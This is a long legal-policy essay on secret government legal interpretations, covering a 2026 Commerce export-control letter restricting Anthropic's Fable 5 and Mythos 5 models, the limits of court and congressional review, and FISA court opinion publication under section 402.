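Lutnick's letter of 12 June to Anthropic contained a confidential interpretation that outsiders could test within days. He required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export or deemed re-export" of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, according to the copy quoted by News Times. But the models ran on servers under Anthropic's control, and customers typed requests to them over the internet. The letter could therefore stop a foreign customer from using Fable 5 only if using it counted as an export.

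A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in Seattle shows a Brazilian colleague the controlled design of a jet engine, that counts as an export to Brazil under American law. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

The difficult word is *release*. BIS, Commerce's export-control office, explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that potential access isn't a release either, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Suppose a German student in Ohio asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in her code. She sees the answer, but not the model's source code or its weights, the billions of numbers that someone would need to run a copy. On BIS's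 traditional approach, nobody has released the model to her.

Both legal grounds in the letter give Commerce power over exports, but neither establishes that a person who uses a hosted model has received an export. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, applies if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), covers emerging technologies. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an expert who said Commerce had never used that statutory power before.

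Once the letter was public, lawyers compared it with what BIS had written before. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that Lutnick's interpretation seemed to contradict. In them, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website, and businesses had relied on them for years.

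In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law rather than to create a new power.

Another objection is that the letter is too broad. The regulation deals with military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick restricted every foreign person, including the German student and Anthropic's Canadian staff. According to Reuters, he said he feared diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But the Harvard Law Review notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

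The model also has to be "technology" in the legal sense, which means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick named no such item. It adds that a Biden administration rule covered only a model's weights, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule in 2025.

The same statute requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control. In a U.S. House of Representatives letter of 18 June, four members of Congress asked whether Lutnick had met these requirements. BIS answered that the controls needed no interagency review, S&P Global reported.

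### The best case for Commerce

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, Loveless (2026) presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern because it has both civilian and military uses. If a foreign spy can use Fable 5 to break into a power station, it makes little practical difference to the victims that the weights stayed in America.

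Commerce could turn this into a legal argument by focusing on the model's output. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, because it is information needed to develop an item the regulations already cover. Release would then no longer be a problem, since the user receives the answer. But the student's corrected code would not be controlled just because the same model could have written a weapon for someone else. To justify cutting her off, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the company and the government disagreed.

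The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't write about outputs, and that answers a model has not yet given are only potential. Mayer Brown thinks the letter can still be read narrowly, as an attempt to control the models' offensive outputs and not a claim of power over AI models in general.

Commerce's other argument comes from *distillation*, in which users send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. This can transfer much of the original's skill without anyone obtaining the weights. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. Officials could argue that access amounts to release if it lets a rival rebuild the technology.

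The regulations deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, but BIS still excludes object code from the definition of a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it shouldn't make giving access to a model a release either.

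Distillation may be a greater danger than the comparison suggests, because a laboratory can automate it and the result can be worth billions. But it requires a huge number of questions, so it would be a good reason to restrict an account that sends millions of them but not a student who sends ten. The danger also doesn't depend much on nationality, since a foreign laboratory could pay an American to collect the answers.

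Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, when he had only Anthropic's description of the order. He thought export law fitted the weights best and arguably covered dangerous outputs, but he found it "far from clear" that remote use of a model was an export. The Harvard Law Review, which had the letter itself, called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Despite their different wording, both assessments treat access as the weakest part of the government's theory.

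### What confidentiality contributed to the letter

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes ordinary "is informed" letters about chip sales. These letters rarely need to explain what an export is, because everyone agrees that shipping a chip to China is one. Lutnick used the same short form for a question on which BIS had published the opposite view, stating his conclusion in the words "including deemed export" without arguing for it. The FISA court's phone orders similarly repeated the statute's words about relevance without explaining how the records met the test.

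If Commerce had proposed this interpretation as a public rule, software companies would probably have cited the three advisory opinions in their first comments. Officials might then have abandoned the theory, or explained why a frontier model differs from an accounting program in the cloud. But officials were in a hurry, and a rushed public order might have been just as poorly reasoned, so it's impossible to tell from the letter alone how much of its weakness came from secrecy and how much from haste.

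Unlike the people whose phone records the NSA collected, Anthropic knew about the interpretation and had good reason to look for its weaknesses. It chose to negotiate instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm that recommends this approach to others. A company that wants its product back on sale within days may not care whether officials got the law right. Legion, an Anthropic customer, did sue on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

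Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, but ending a licence requirement does not withdraw the interpretation behind it. When Lutnick let Anthropic's approved partners use Mythos 5 on 26 June, he wrote that no licence would be needed for exports to them, "including deemed exports and reexports", according to Axios, so he was still treating access as an export. The three advisory opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June, so a company with foreign customers could find support in the department's own documents for either view of whether access is an export.

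## Whether courts, Congress and developers can check what the public cannot see

A court could decide whether access to a model is an export, but only if someone brings a case it may hear. Whether a confidential AI ruling is really "unreviewable" depends on who knows about it, whether any of them wants to challenge it, and how much a judge may consider.

### A customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the software company that lost access to Fable 5 for eighteen days, sued in the federal district court in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party. MLex reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review notes that Legion also relied on a limit in sanctions law that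 protects "informational materials", arguing that a model or its answers might qualify.

Legion got its model back a week later because Anthropic agreed to security commitments, not because a judge ruled on the directive. Federal courts decide live disputes, so they usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the order. They make an exception for orders that end too soon to be litigated and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. Eighteen days is short, but Legion would also need good reason to expect another shutdown. Without one, Commerce could use the same disputed interpretation in a series of brief orders without a court ever ruling on it.

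### The narrow review of export orders

A company can normally ask a court to set aside an agency's decision because officials misread the law, ignored the evidence or skipped a required step. Congress removed that option for most export controls. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts Commerce's actions under the 2018 export statute from the usual judicial review, with two narrow exceptions. It also exempts Commerce from the usual duty to propose rules publicly and take comments. It does not exempt Commerce from FOIA, so people can still request the records.

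The remaining option is *ultra vires* review, in which a court decides whether an agency has plainly acted outside its powers. FedEx sought this review after paying Commerce $370,000 and later $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped ship goods abroad without the required licences. It argued that Commerce could not penalise a courier for unknowingly helping with an illegal export.

In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Millett (2022) upheld the dismissal of the company's case. She held that a claim like this succeeds only if the agency openly crossed a line that Congress drew, and that ordinary mistakes of law or fact are not enough. Quoting an earlier court, she called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw late in an American football game.

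Eleven days later the same court applied this test to Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had restricted exports to the mill over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) ruled for Commerce and added that courts owe officials extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

Changji's arguments closely resembled those that lawyers later made against the June letter. Changji pointed to a pending bill that would have expressly covered human rights abuses, just as critics of the letter pointed to the Remote Access Security Act. Katsas answered that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal prohibition. Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulations, but Katsas doubted that *ultra vires* review covers such a claim. The best objection to the June letter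 is the same kind of claim, that Lutnick stretched the word "release" beyond what Commerce's regulations and guidance allow, so a judge could agree with it and still dismiss the case.

A challenger might do better by arguing that Commerce skipped the interagency process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. That requirement is the kind of specific command from Congress needed to meet the test. Commerce would answer that it was using a separate power to impose interim controls, and the challenger would then have to show that the statute clearly requires the process for those too.

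Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. FedEx argued that penalising it without proof of knowledge violated due process. The trial court considered and rejected the argument, and FedEx did not appeal on that point. A developer could claim that officials had punished it without fair notice or had retaliated against its speech. Neither claim requires a court to decide whether remote access is an export, so a developer could win without changing Commerce's interpretation.

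Congress could restore fuller review by changing section 4821 or writing a separate law for AI. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting frontier models. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a narrow emergency power that would require officials to put their findings in writing, observe strict time limits and defend the restriction in court, where the government would bear the burden of proof.

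### Proving an injury from a secret decision

Legion could at least show that the shutdown had hurt it. Anyone who sues in federal court needs *standing*, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling could repair. Standing is hard to prove if the conduct is secret.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702, the law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the NSA was likely to watch, and some had begun travelling to meet them in person. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no standing to sue, because an injury must be "certainly impending" and they could only guess whether the NSA would intercept their communications. The Court also held that they could not create an injury by spending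 money to avoid surveillance that might never happen.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception was about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. The government had already intercepted the communications of a man one of the lawyers had represented, including some 10,000 telephone calls. Justice Samuel Alito answered for the majority that officials had intercepted them under an older law.

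The challengers also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito replied that this was wrong and would not be a reason to let them sue even if it were true. A company that officials order to help with surveillance can contest the order before the FISA court, and one that did so under an earlier law had standing but lost. Alito added that officials must notify people before using information from such surveillance against them in legal proceedings, and that those people can then challenge the surveillance.

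Three months later, Snowden's first leak revealed an order covering a telephone company that the ACLU had used. The ACLU could use the order as evidence, and the Second Circuit accepted that it had standing to challenge the phone records programme. The lawsuit concerned a different law from section 702, whose earlier challengers had no such document and could only describe a risk of surveillance.

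Suppose officials secretly exempt a model from the 30-day review, and a hospital fears that hackers will use the model against it. The hospital would have to show that officials had granted the exemption, that a review would have caught the danger, and that someone was about to attack it in particular. It probably couldn't show any of these. A rival laboratory would have a better claim, since courts often accept lost business as an injury, but it would need to know about the exemption.

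A restriction is much easier to challenge than a secret exemption because the people who lose something notice. Legion's engineers knew within hours that Fable 5 had stopped working. If officials had instead secretly excused a dangerous model from review, its customers would have seen it for sale without noticing that it had skipped review.

### Evidence that no judge may use

A plaintiff with standing may still be unable to use the evidence. Under the *state secrets privilege*, the government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and a judge decides whether the danger is real.

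The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without requiring any judge to read it. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment but described maintenance failures.

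The state secrets privilege can also defeat a company that already knows some of the secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had ended a contract with two companies to build a stealth aircraft because they were behind schedule. The companies answered that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court decided that courts could not judge this defence without exposing military secrets, so it left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began.

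An AI developer would be in a similar position if officials blocked its model because of a classified test. It could run its own tests, but it could not show that the government's test was faulty if neither side could describe that test in court. A judge can sometimes examine secret evidence privately, but the developer may then have no chance to respond to it.

The government might not need the privilege to defend an export order. In *ultra vires* review, judges hardly look at the evidence behind a decision, so Commerce could win without producing any. The privilege would matter more if a developer claimed retaliation, because the court would have to ask why officials acted.

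### Why a developer may keep quiet

Developers usually know about the rulings that affect them, so they are in the best position to sue. But a developer that receives an exemption has no injury to sue over and does not want to lose its advantage.

An unfavourable ruling gives a developer a reason to sue, but the developer may have stronger reasons to settle. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before the June letter arrived, at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick for talks. A lawsuit might have taken months, with Fable 5 off the market throughout.

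A settlement can also prevent a later challenge. FedEx gave up its right to contest either agreement in court, so it could challenge only Commerce's general interpretation. Developers that accept private conditions in return for permission to release a model could give up a similar right, and outsiders might never learn of it.

### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Even so, a leading developer that depends on the government's goodwill has sued it. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in March.

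Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), she found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it the notice that due process requires, and departed from established procedures. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and some of its claims against individual agencies.

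The lawsuit also forced officials to show their reasons. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Lin described the record they had submitted to justify the measures as "slim". She had said in July that it had "gotten worse for the government" after emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a senior Pentagon official came out. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. When an official cites national security in a confidential letter, a court can sometimes find out how strong the evidence is.

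Anthropic lost its separate, narrower case in Washington. On 25 September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to keep Claude out of its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

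Anthropic's decision to sue shows that dependence on the government doesn't always silence a developer. The company was suing the Pentagon while it negotiated with Commerce in June, and Lin noted that officials were still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work. But the Pentagon's measures were already public and threatened a large part of Anthropic's business, so the company had little to gain by keeping quiet. A confidential order to delay a model by three weeks would be much easier to accept.

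The dispute also gave other developers reasons to avoid a fight with the government. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the first measures against Anthropic. DW reported that defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in government work. Hegseth publicly celebrated when Commerce restricted Fable 5. These events do not prove that officials chose the June restriction as revenge, but a smaller laboratory might not want to risk retaliation.

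### "All lawful purposes"

The contract terms in that dispute directly raise the problem of secret interpretation. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out the two uses it opposed. The government has since proposed similar terms for all the AI it buys, according to HSF Kramer.

A contract that limits an AI system to "lawful" uses forbids only what the law already forbids. In practice, the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what that covers, sometimes in classified opinions. If the NSA had bought an AI system under such a contract in 2010, it could have used it to analyse every American's phone records, because the FISA court had secretly approved their collection. The supplier would have had no ground for refusing until a public court disagreed in 2015.

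Some uses of AI may be lawful even on an ordinary reading of the law. For example, according to Amodei in Tom's Hardware, officials can, without a warrant, buy information about Americans from data brokers and have AI combine it into a profile of each person. A promise to act lawfully would not prevent this, but a clause banning mass domestic surveillance might.

The Pentagon can reasonably answer that nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the military operates, and Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. But a court can interpret a specific ban without first deciding what surveillance law allows. Enforcement still depends on somebody noticing a breach, and a supplier may see very little of what happens on a classified network. If the supplier did find out and sue, the state secrets privilege could stop the case.

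### What Congress has seen

Congress can demand documents without proving an injury, but its demands may go unmet. In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats that officials said were carrying drugs. By early October it had carried out at least four strikes in the Caribbean. Lawmakers had by then asked repeatedly for OLC's opinion on the strikes without getting it, KION reported.

On 12 November officials let members of Congress and their staff read the opinion. They put 20 copies in a secure room, which caused delays, according to The Intercept (2025). Access was still better than for the phone records programme, which most members had to read about without their staff. One senator said afterwards that the opinion was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", as quoted in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

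Later that month senators asked for a public version with redactions. In their letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2025), they pointed out that the Justice Department had published its opinions on strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. Officials did not publish the boat strikes opinion, but in January 2026 they released a heavily redacted OLC opinion on the operation that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It was dated 23 December, eleven days before the operation, according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). Releasing one opinion within weeks while withholding the other suggests that officials were deciding case by case what to publish.

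The ACLU and two other groups sued to obtain the boat strikes opinion. *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2026) reports that a federal court in New York heard arguments on 24 June. In a July letter to that court, the ACLU (2026) quoted a senior Democratic senator who asked why the department would not release the opinion to him and others, even in a classified setting. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche answered that the head of OLC had offered several times to explain it to senators. The senator's complaint is hard to reconcile with the reading room in November, though he may have missed that opportunity or wanted a copy to keep.

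By then, the senator said, there had been 66 strikes and more than 220 people had died. Reading the opinion had not led Congress to stop the strikes. Some members may have agreed with the opinion or supported the strikes anyway. Access to a secret opinion helps only if enough members want to act, and it doesn't let them show the text to voters who might change their minds.

Members of Congress have also had to ask for information about the AI framework. In August, the month companies read it at the White House, senators wrote to request an unclassified account of the policy. Officials may since have briefed some members privately on its terms, but those members could not necessarily repeat them in a public debate.

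Export law gives Congress one automatic warning. Under section 4821, the President must tell two congressional committees in advance about any proposed change to the export regulations and explain why. A letter to one company presumably doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text of the regulations. Commerce could therefore give "export" a new meaning in such a letter without notifying either committee.

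### A lawyer for the absent side

Secret proceedings can include someone whose job is to disagree. Since 2015 the FISA court has been able to call on a group of security-cleared outside lawyers, known as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. The judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds it inappropriate, and may appoint one in other cases. In most years the court has made only a few appointments while deciding hundreds of applications. The low number is consistent with Judge Bates's view that most cases don't need them.

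Court review has had mixed results. In 2015 the former prosecutor Amy Jeffress argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed and approved the rules for these searches, but he ordered the FBI to report when they led its staff to review information about Americans.

Three years later Judge James Boasberg largely agreed with the outside lawyers. He found the FBI's search rules unlawful, partly because the bureau didn't keep separate records of searches about Americans. The review court upheld that part of his decision in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules to require staff to write down why they were searching for an American before reading the results.

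These outside lawyers cannot appeal on their own, and they are less useful against false statements of fact. No outside lawyer took part when the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea without waiting for a court. Before officials told a laboratory that an improved version of a reviewed model doesn't need another review, a lawyer with a security clearance could argue for the ordinary meaning of "model". The lawyer would speak for those who can't take part, such as a competitor waiting for its own review or a hospital worried about hackers. In an emergency like the one in June, officials could act first and hear the other side within a week.

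The main weakness of having a lawyer contest the regulator's confidential rulings is that the lawyer would have to persuade the officials who wanted them, whereas a lawyer appointed by the FISA court argues before an independent judge. The regulator might also struggle to find lawyers who understand frontier AI, have a security clearance and don't work for an AI laboratory. Sending each of the lawyer's objections to the relevant congressional committees would help, because members would learn which interpretations were in dispute and could read the arguments against them.

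## Whether a duty to publish significant interpretations works

If officials had to publish their interpretations of the law, people without a security clearance could check them for mistakes. Congress created such a duty for FISA court opinions in 2015, and the public has since read many rulings that would once have stayed secret. But in 2026 Congress fought over a surveillance law while the court's latest major ruling on it was still classified.

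### What section 402 requires

The duty comes from section 402 of the USA FREEDOM Act, the law that ended the bulk phone records programme. It is now in section 1872 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It puts the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies, in charge of publication, in consultation with the Attorney General.

The DNI must review every decision, order or opinion of the FISA court or its review court that contains a "significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". Congress didn't define "significant" and gave only one example, a new reading of "specific selection term", which means a name, phone number or similar detail that narrows a request for records. An order that applies settled law to a new suspect would not count. The executive branch decides which interpretations are significant, but officials would find it hard to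 call an opinion insignificant if a judge had appointed an outside lawyer because the case raised a "novel or significant" interpretation.

The DNI must then publish the opinion "to the greatest extent practicable", but may redact it. Congress set no minimum for how much text must remain, and no judge has to approve the redactions. A reader who thinks officials have hidden too much can sue under FOIA, but courts usually defer to classification claims.

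The DNI can also withhold an entire opinion if that is necessary to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods. The Attorney General must then publish a summary of the interpretation and state that it is not part of the court's opinion. Officials may leave out the background and other interpretations the court relied on if national security requires it. Read literally, the section doesn't let them leave out the main interpretation. But it sets no such minimum for a redacted opinion, so officials can publish 20 pages and black out the few words that show what the court decided.

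At first the DNI had no deadline. In 2024 Congress required officials to finish each review within 180 days of starting it, which lets them delay the deadline by starting late.

### How long publication has taken

Nobody can calculate how often officials comply, because section 402 doesn't require them to list the opinions they consider significant. The DNI's office (ODNI) released at least four opinions in 2023, but that shows little about its compliance unless we also know how many it should have released.

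The court's main rulings on section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications, are easier to track. The government must regularly ask the court to approve its procedures, so outsiders know roughly when to expect a ruling.

| Ruling | Release | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2015 | 19 April 2016 | 165 |
| 26 April 2017 | 11 May 2017 | 15 |
| 18 October 2018 | 8 October 2019 | 355 |
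| 6 December 2019 | 4 September 2020 | 273 |
| 18 November 2020 | 26 April 2021 | 159 |
| 21 April 2022 | 19 May 2023 | 393 |
| 11 April 2023 | 21 July 2023 | 101 |
| 17 March 2026 | Still secret on 24 November 2026 | More than 250 |

The median delay for the seven released rulings in the table was 165 days, and four came out within 180. The 2018 ruling took longer partly because the government appealed. Officials can evidently review a long opinion quickly when they want to, since they released the 99-page 2017 ruling in 15 days, soon after the NSA had announced that it was giving up the kind of collection the court had criticised.

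Officials released all seven as redacted opinions rather than as summaries. The redactions matter most when the court approves something new. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* explained that the court had approved a "highly sensitive technique" only after hearing from an outside lawyer, and that the government had changed the NSA's procedures in response to the concerns raised. Readers learned that the technique had worried a judge, but they did not learn what it was.

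The duty also hasn't ended the need for lawsuits. The ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse* credits a FOIA suit the group filed in February 2023 with the release of one of two opinions. ODNI might have published that opinion anyway, but the ACLU had no way to be sure.

### Opinions from before 2015

Congress didn't state whether section 402 covers older opinions, and the government has read it as covering only those issued after the law passed in June 2015. That reading excludes opinions from the years when the court approved the bulk programmes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*, Judge Bates had already acknowledged several "legally significant decisions that remain classified". The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for older opinions under FOIA in 2016, and the government released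 dozens with redactions.

The ACLU relied instead on the First Amendment, which gives the public a right to attend criminal trials and see some court records. To decide whether the right applies, judges usually ask whether the proceeding has traditionally been open and whether openness helps it work well. In 2016 the ACLU asked the FISA court to apply this right to its major opinions from September 2001 to June 2015. The ACLU's argument from tradition was weak if judged by the history of the FISA court itself, which had always worked in secret, but much stronger if judged by the practice of other courts, which normally publish their interpretations of statutes.

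The judges in that case never chose between these comparisons, because the FISA court and its review court held in 2020 that they had no power to consider the claim. Congress had given them authority over surveillance and little else. On 1 November 2021 the Supreme Court refused to hear the ACLU's appeal. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, objecting that on the government's view no court in the country could decide whether the right existed.

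The refusal leaves the constitutional question open, but in practice the public has only the rights Congress gives it in section 402 and FOIA. An ACLU victory would have done little to help people read confidential AI rulings, because the right the ACLU claimed concerns the work of courts, and an AI regulator would be an agency.

### The provider whose service is secret

The best test of section 402 so far is a dispute about who has to help the NSA. Under section 702, the government can issue a directive requiring an "electronic communication service provider" to assist with surveillance. Before 2024, that term covered telecommunications carriers, electronic communication services, remote computing services, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications.

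In 2022 a company whose name remains secret received a directive to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary". It accepted that some of its services fell within the definition but asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to excuse another. ODNI released the court's *Opinion and Order* (2023) with most of the legal reasoning readable.

The judge looked at the disputed service on its own, because a company can be a communications provider in one part of its business and not in another. The government argued that this service was an "electronic communication service", which the law defines as one that gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". The judge noted that courts had applied those words to telephone companies, internet providers and email services, and found this company's role much more limited. The judge compared it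 to supplying a smartphone, which people use to send messages that a network carries. The judge also rejected the government's fallback argument that the company was some other "communication service provider" with access to messages. The review court agreed in 2023.

This interpretation was better tested than the court's early approval of bulk phone records collection, because the company's lawyers argued against the government at a hearing. One of them apparently also belonged to the court's panel of outside lawyers.

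Officials published both opinions on 23 August 2023. ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023), the accompanying notice, states that they did so "to the greatest extent practicable". The 2022 opinion was published between about eight and sixteen months after it was issued, but the public can't determine the exact delay because officials blacked out its date. They also blacked out every description of the service, including in the judge's main headings, which begin "When Providing" followed by a blank. In a copy of the same Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion produced under FOIA, officials justified such redactions under the exemptions for national security and for information protected by other statutes.

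Readers could therefore follow a detailed argument about smartphones and email without knowing which service was at issue. The law firm ZwillGen (2023) explained that the court had analysed the company service by service, which is useful to any business that receives a directive. But a business couldn't tell whether the court had excused a service like its own.

Congress changed the definition in April 2024. The definition now covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress excluded homes, community facilities, restaurants, and hotels and similar places. The definition still covers far more than communications companies, since almost every office has a router.

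Attorney General Merrick Garland told senators that the change was a narrowly tailored "technical amendment" made because the FISA court had identified a need for one (Garland 2024). According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2024), Congress intended to cover only the type of company in the secret case, and the government wanted help from an "extremely small" number of such companies.

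In a *Coalition Letter to DNI Gabbard* (2025), advocacy groups attributed the mismatch to drafters using broad words to conceal the target of the court's ruling, because that part of the opinion was classified. Several senators had indicated during the debate that the ruling concerned data centres for cloud computing. Garland instead said that internet technology had changed in 15 years. That could also be a reason for flexible wording, but it does not explain well why officials would need a broad definition that they promised to use for only one type of company.

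Secrecy here seems to have produced a broader law than the government said it needed. The limit on that law was a promise by the Biden administration, and the details were secret. Rudesill's principles would allow a secret limit, because he lets secret law restrict the government's powers. But a business owner can't rely on a restriction she can't read, and a new administration can drop it without telling her. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to colleagues on 13 April 2026 that the Trump administration was not bound by the Biden administration's promise and could order cable repair workers to help it spy (Wyden 2026).

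Senator Mark Warner, who had chaired the Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition. The advocacy group Restore the Fourth complained that the proposed limit would remain classified. The Congressional Research Service still described the broad definition in July 2025.

Officials had a reason for the original redactions, because naming the service in 2023 would have shown foreign targets where the NSA could not compel a company to help. That reason weakened after Congress closed the gap and senators hinted at the answer in public, but the type of company was still classified in March 2025, according to the coalition's letter.

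### The ruling of March 2026

The first big test of the new 180-day limit came when section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. On 17 March the FISA court approved another year of surveillance but criticised how agencies searched the results. *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io article, recounts a WIRED report that analysts were using filters to find Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

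In 2024 Congress required FBI agents to get approval before searching for Americans and to record their reasons. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, a published March 2025 opinion showed that the FBI had been systematically violating those requirements. Members of Congress needed the 2026 ruling to find out whether the rules were now working.

Congress postponed its decision with a 45-day FISA extension at the end of April. As part of the deal, the Intelligence Committee's two leaders wrote to the DNI and the acting Attorney General (Nextgov/FCW, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). Their letter said they expected officials to finish the review and release the ruling within 15 days, according to the text published by Sen. Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*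 (2026). Officials did not release the ruling by then. On 3 June Wyden told colleagues that he had described the court's findings in a classified letter, which they and their cleared staff could read in a secure office.

On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and section 702 expired that month. Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose a loyalist to run ODNI temporarily, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), so it would be wrong to credit the secret ruling with the lapse.

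The surveillance continued because existing court orders remain valid until 17 March 2027. The privacy group EPIC says the court's order is now the only legal document that allows the programme to continue, and Americans cannot read it.

Officials missed the 180-day limit on any plausible count. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, puts the deadline at 13 September, 180 days after the ruling. Officials could argue for a later date because the statute counts from the start of the review. But the committee leaders had written by the end of April that the review was under way, so the deadline was no later than 27 October, 180 days after 30 April.

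Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. EPIC sued under FOIA on 24 November, while the ruling was still secret. Section 402 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and the surveillance doesn't stop if officials publish late.

Officials may even gain from the delay in publishing the ruling. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and supporters of section 702 wanted to renew it before the new Congress met. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), one plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, who favours renewal, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Members might have to vote on the renewal before the public can read what the court found, though this doesn't prove that officials withheld the ruling to help the bill.

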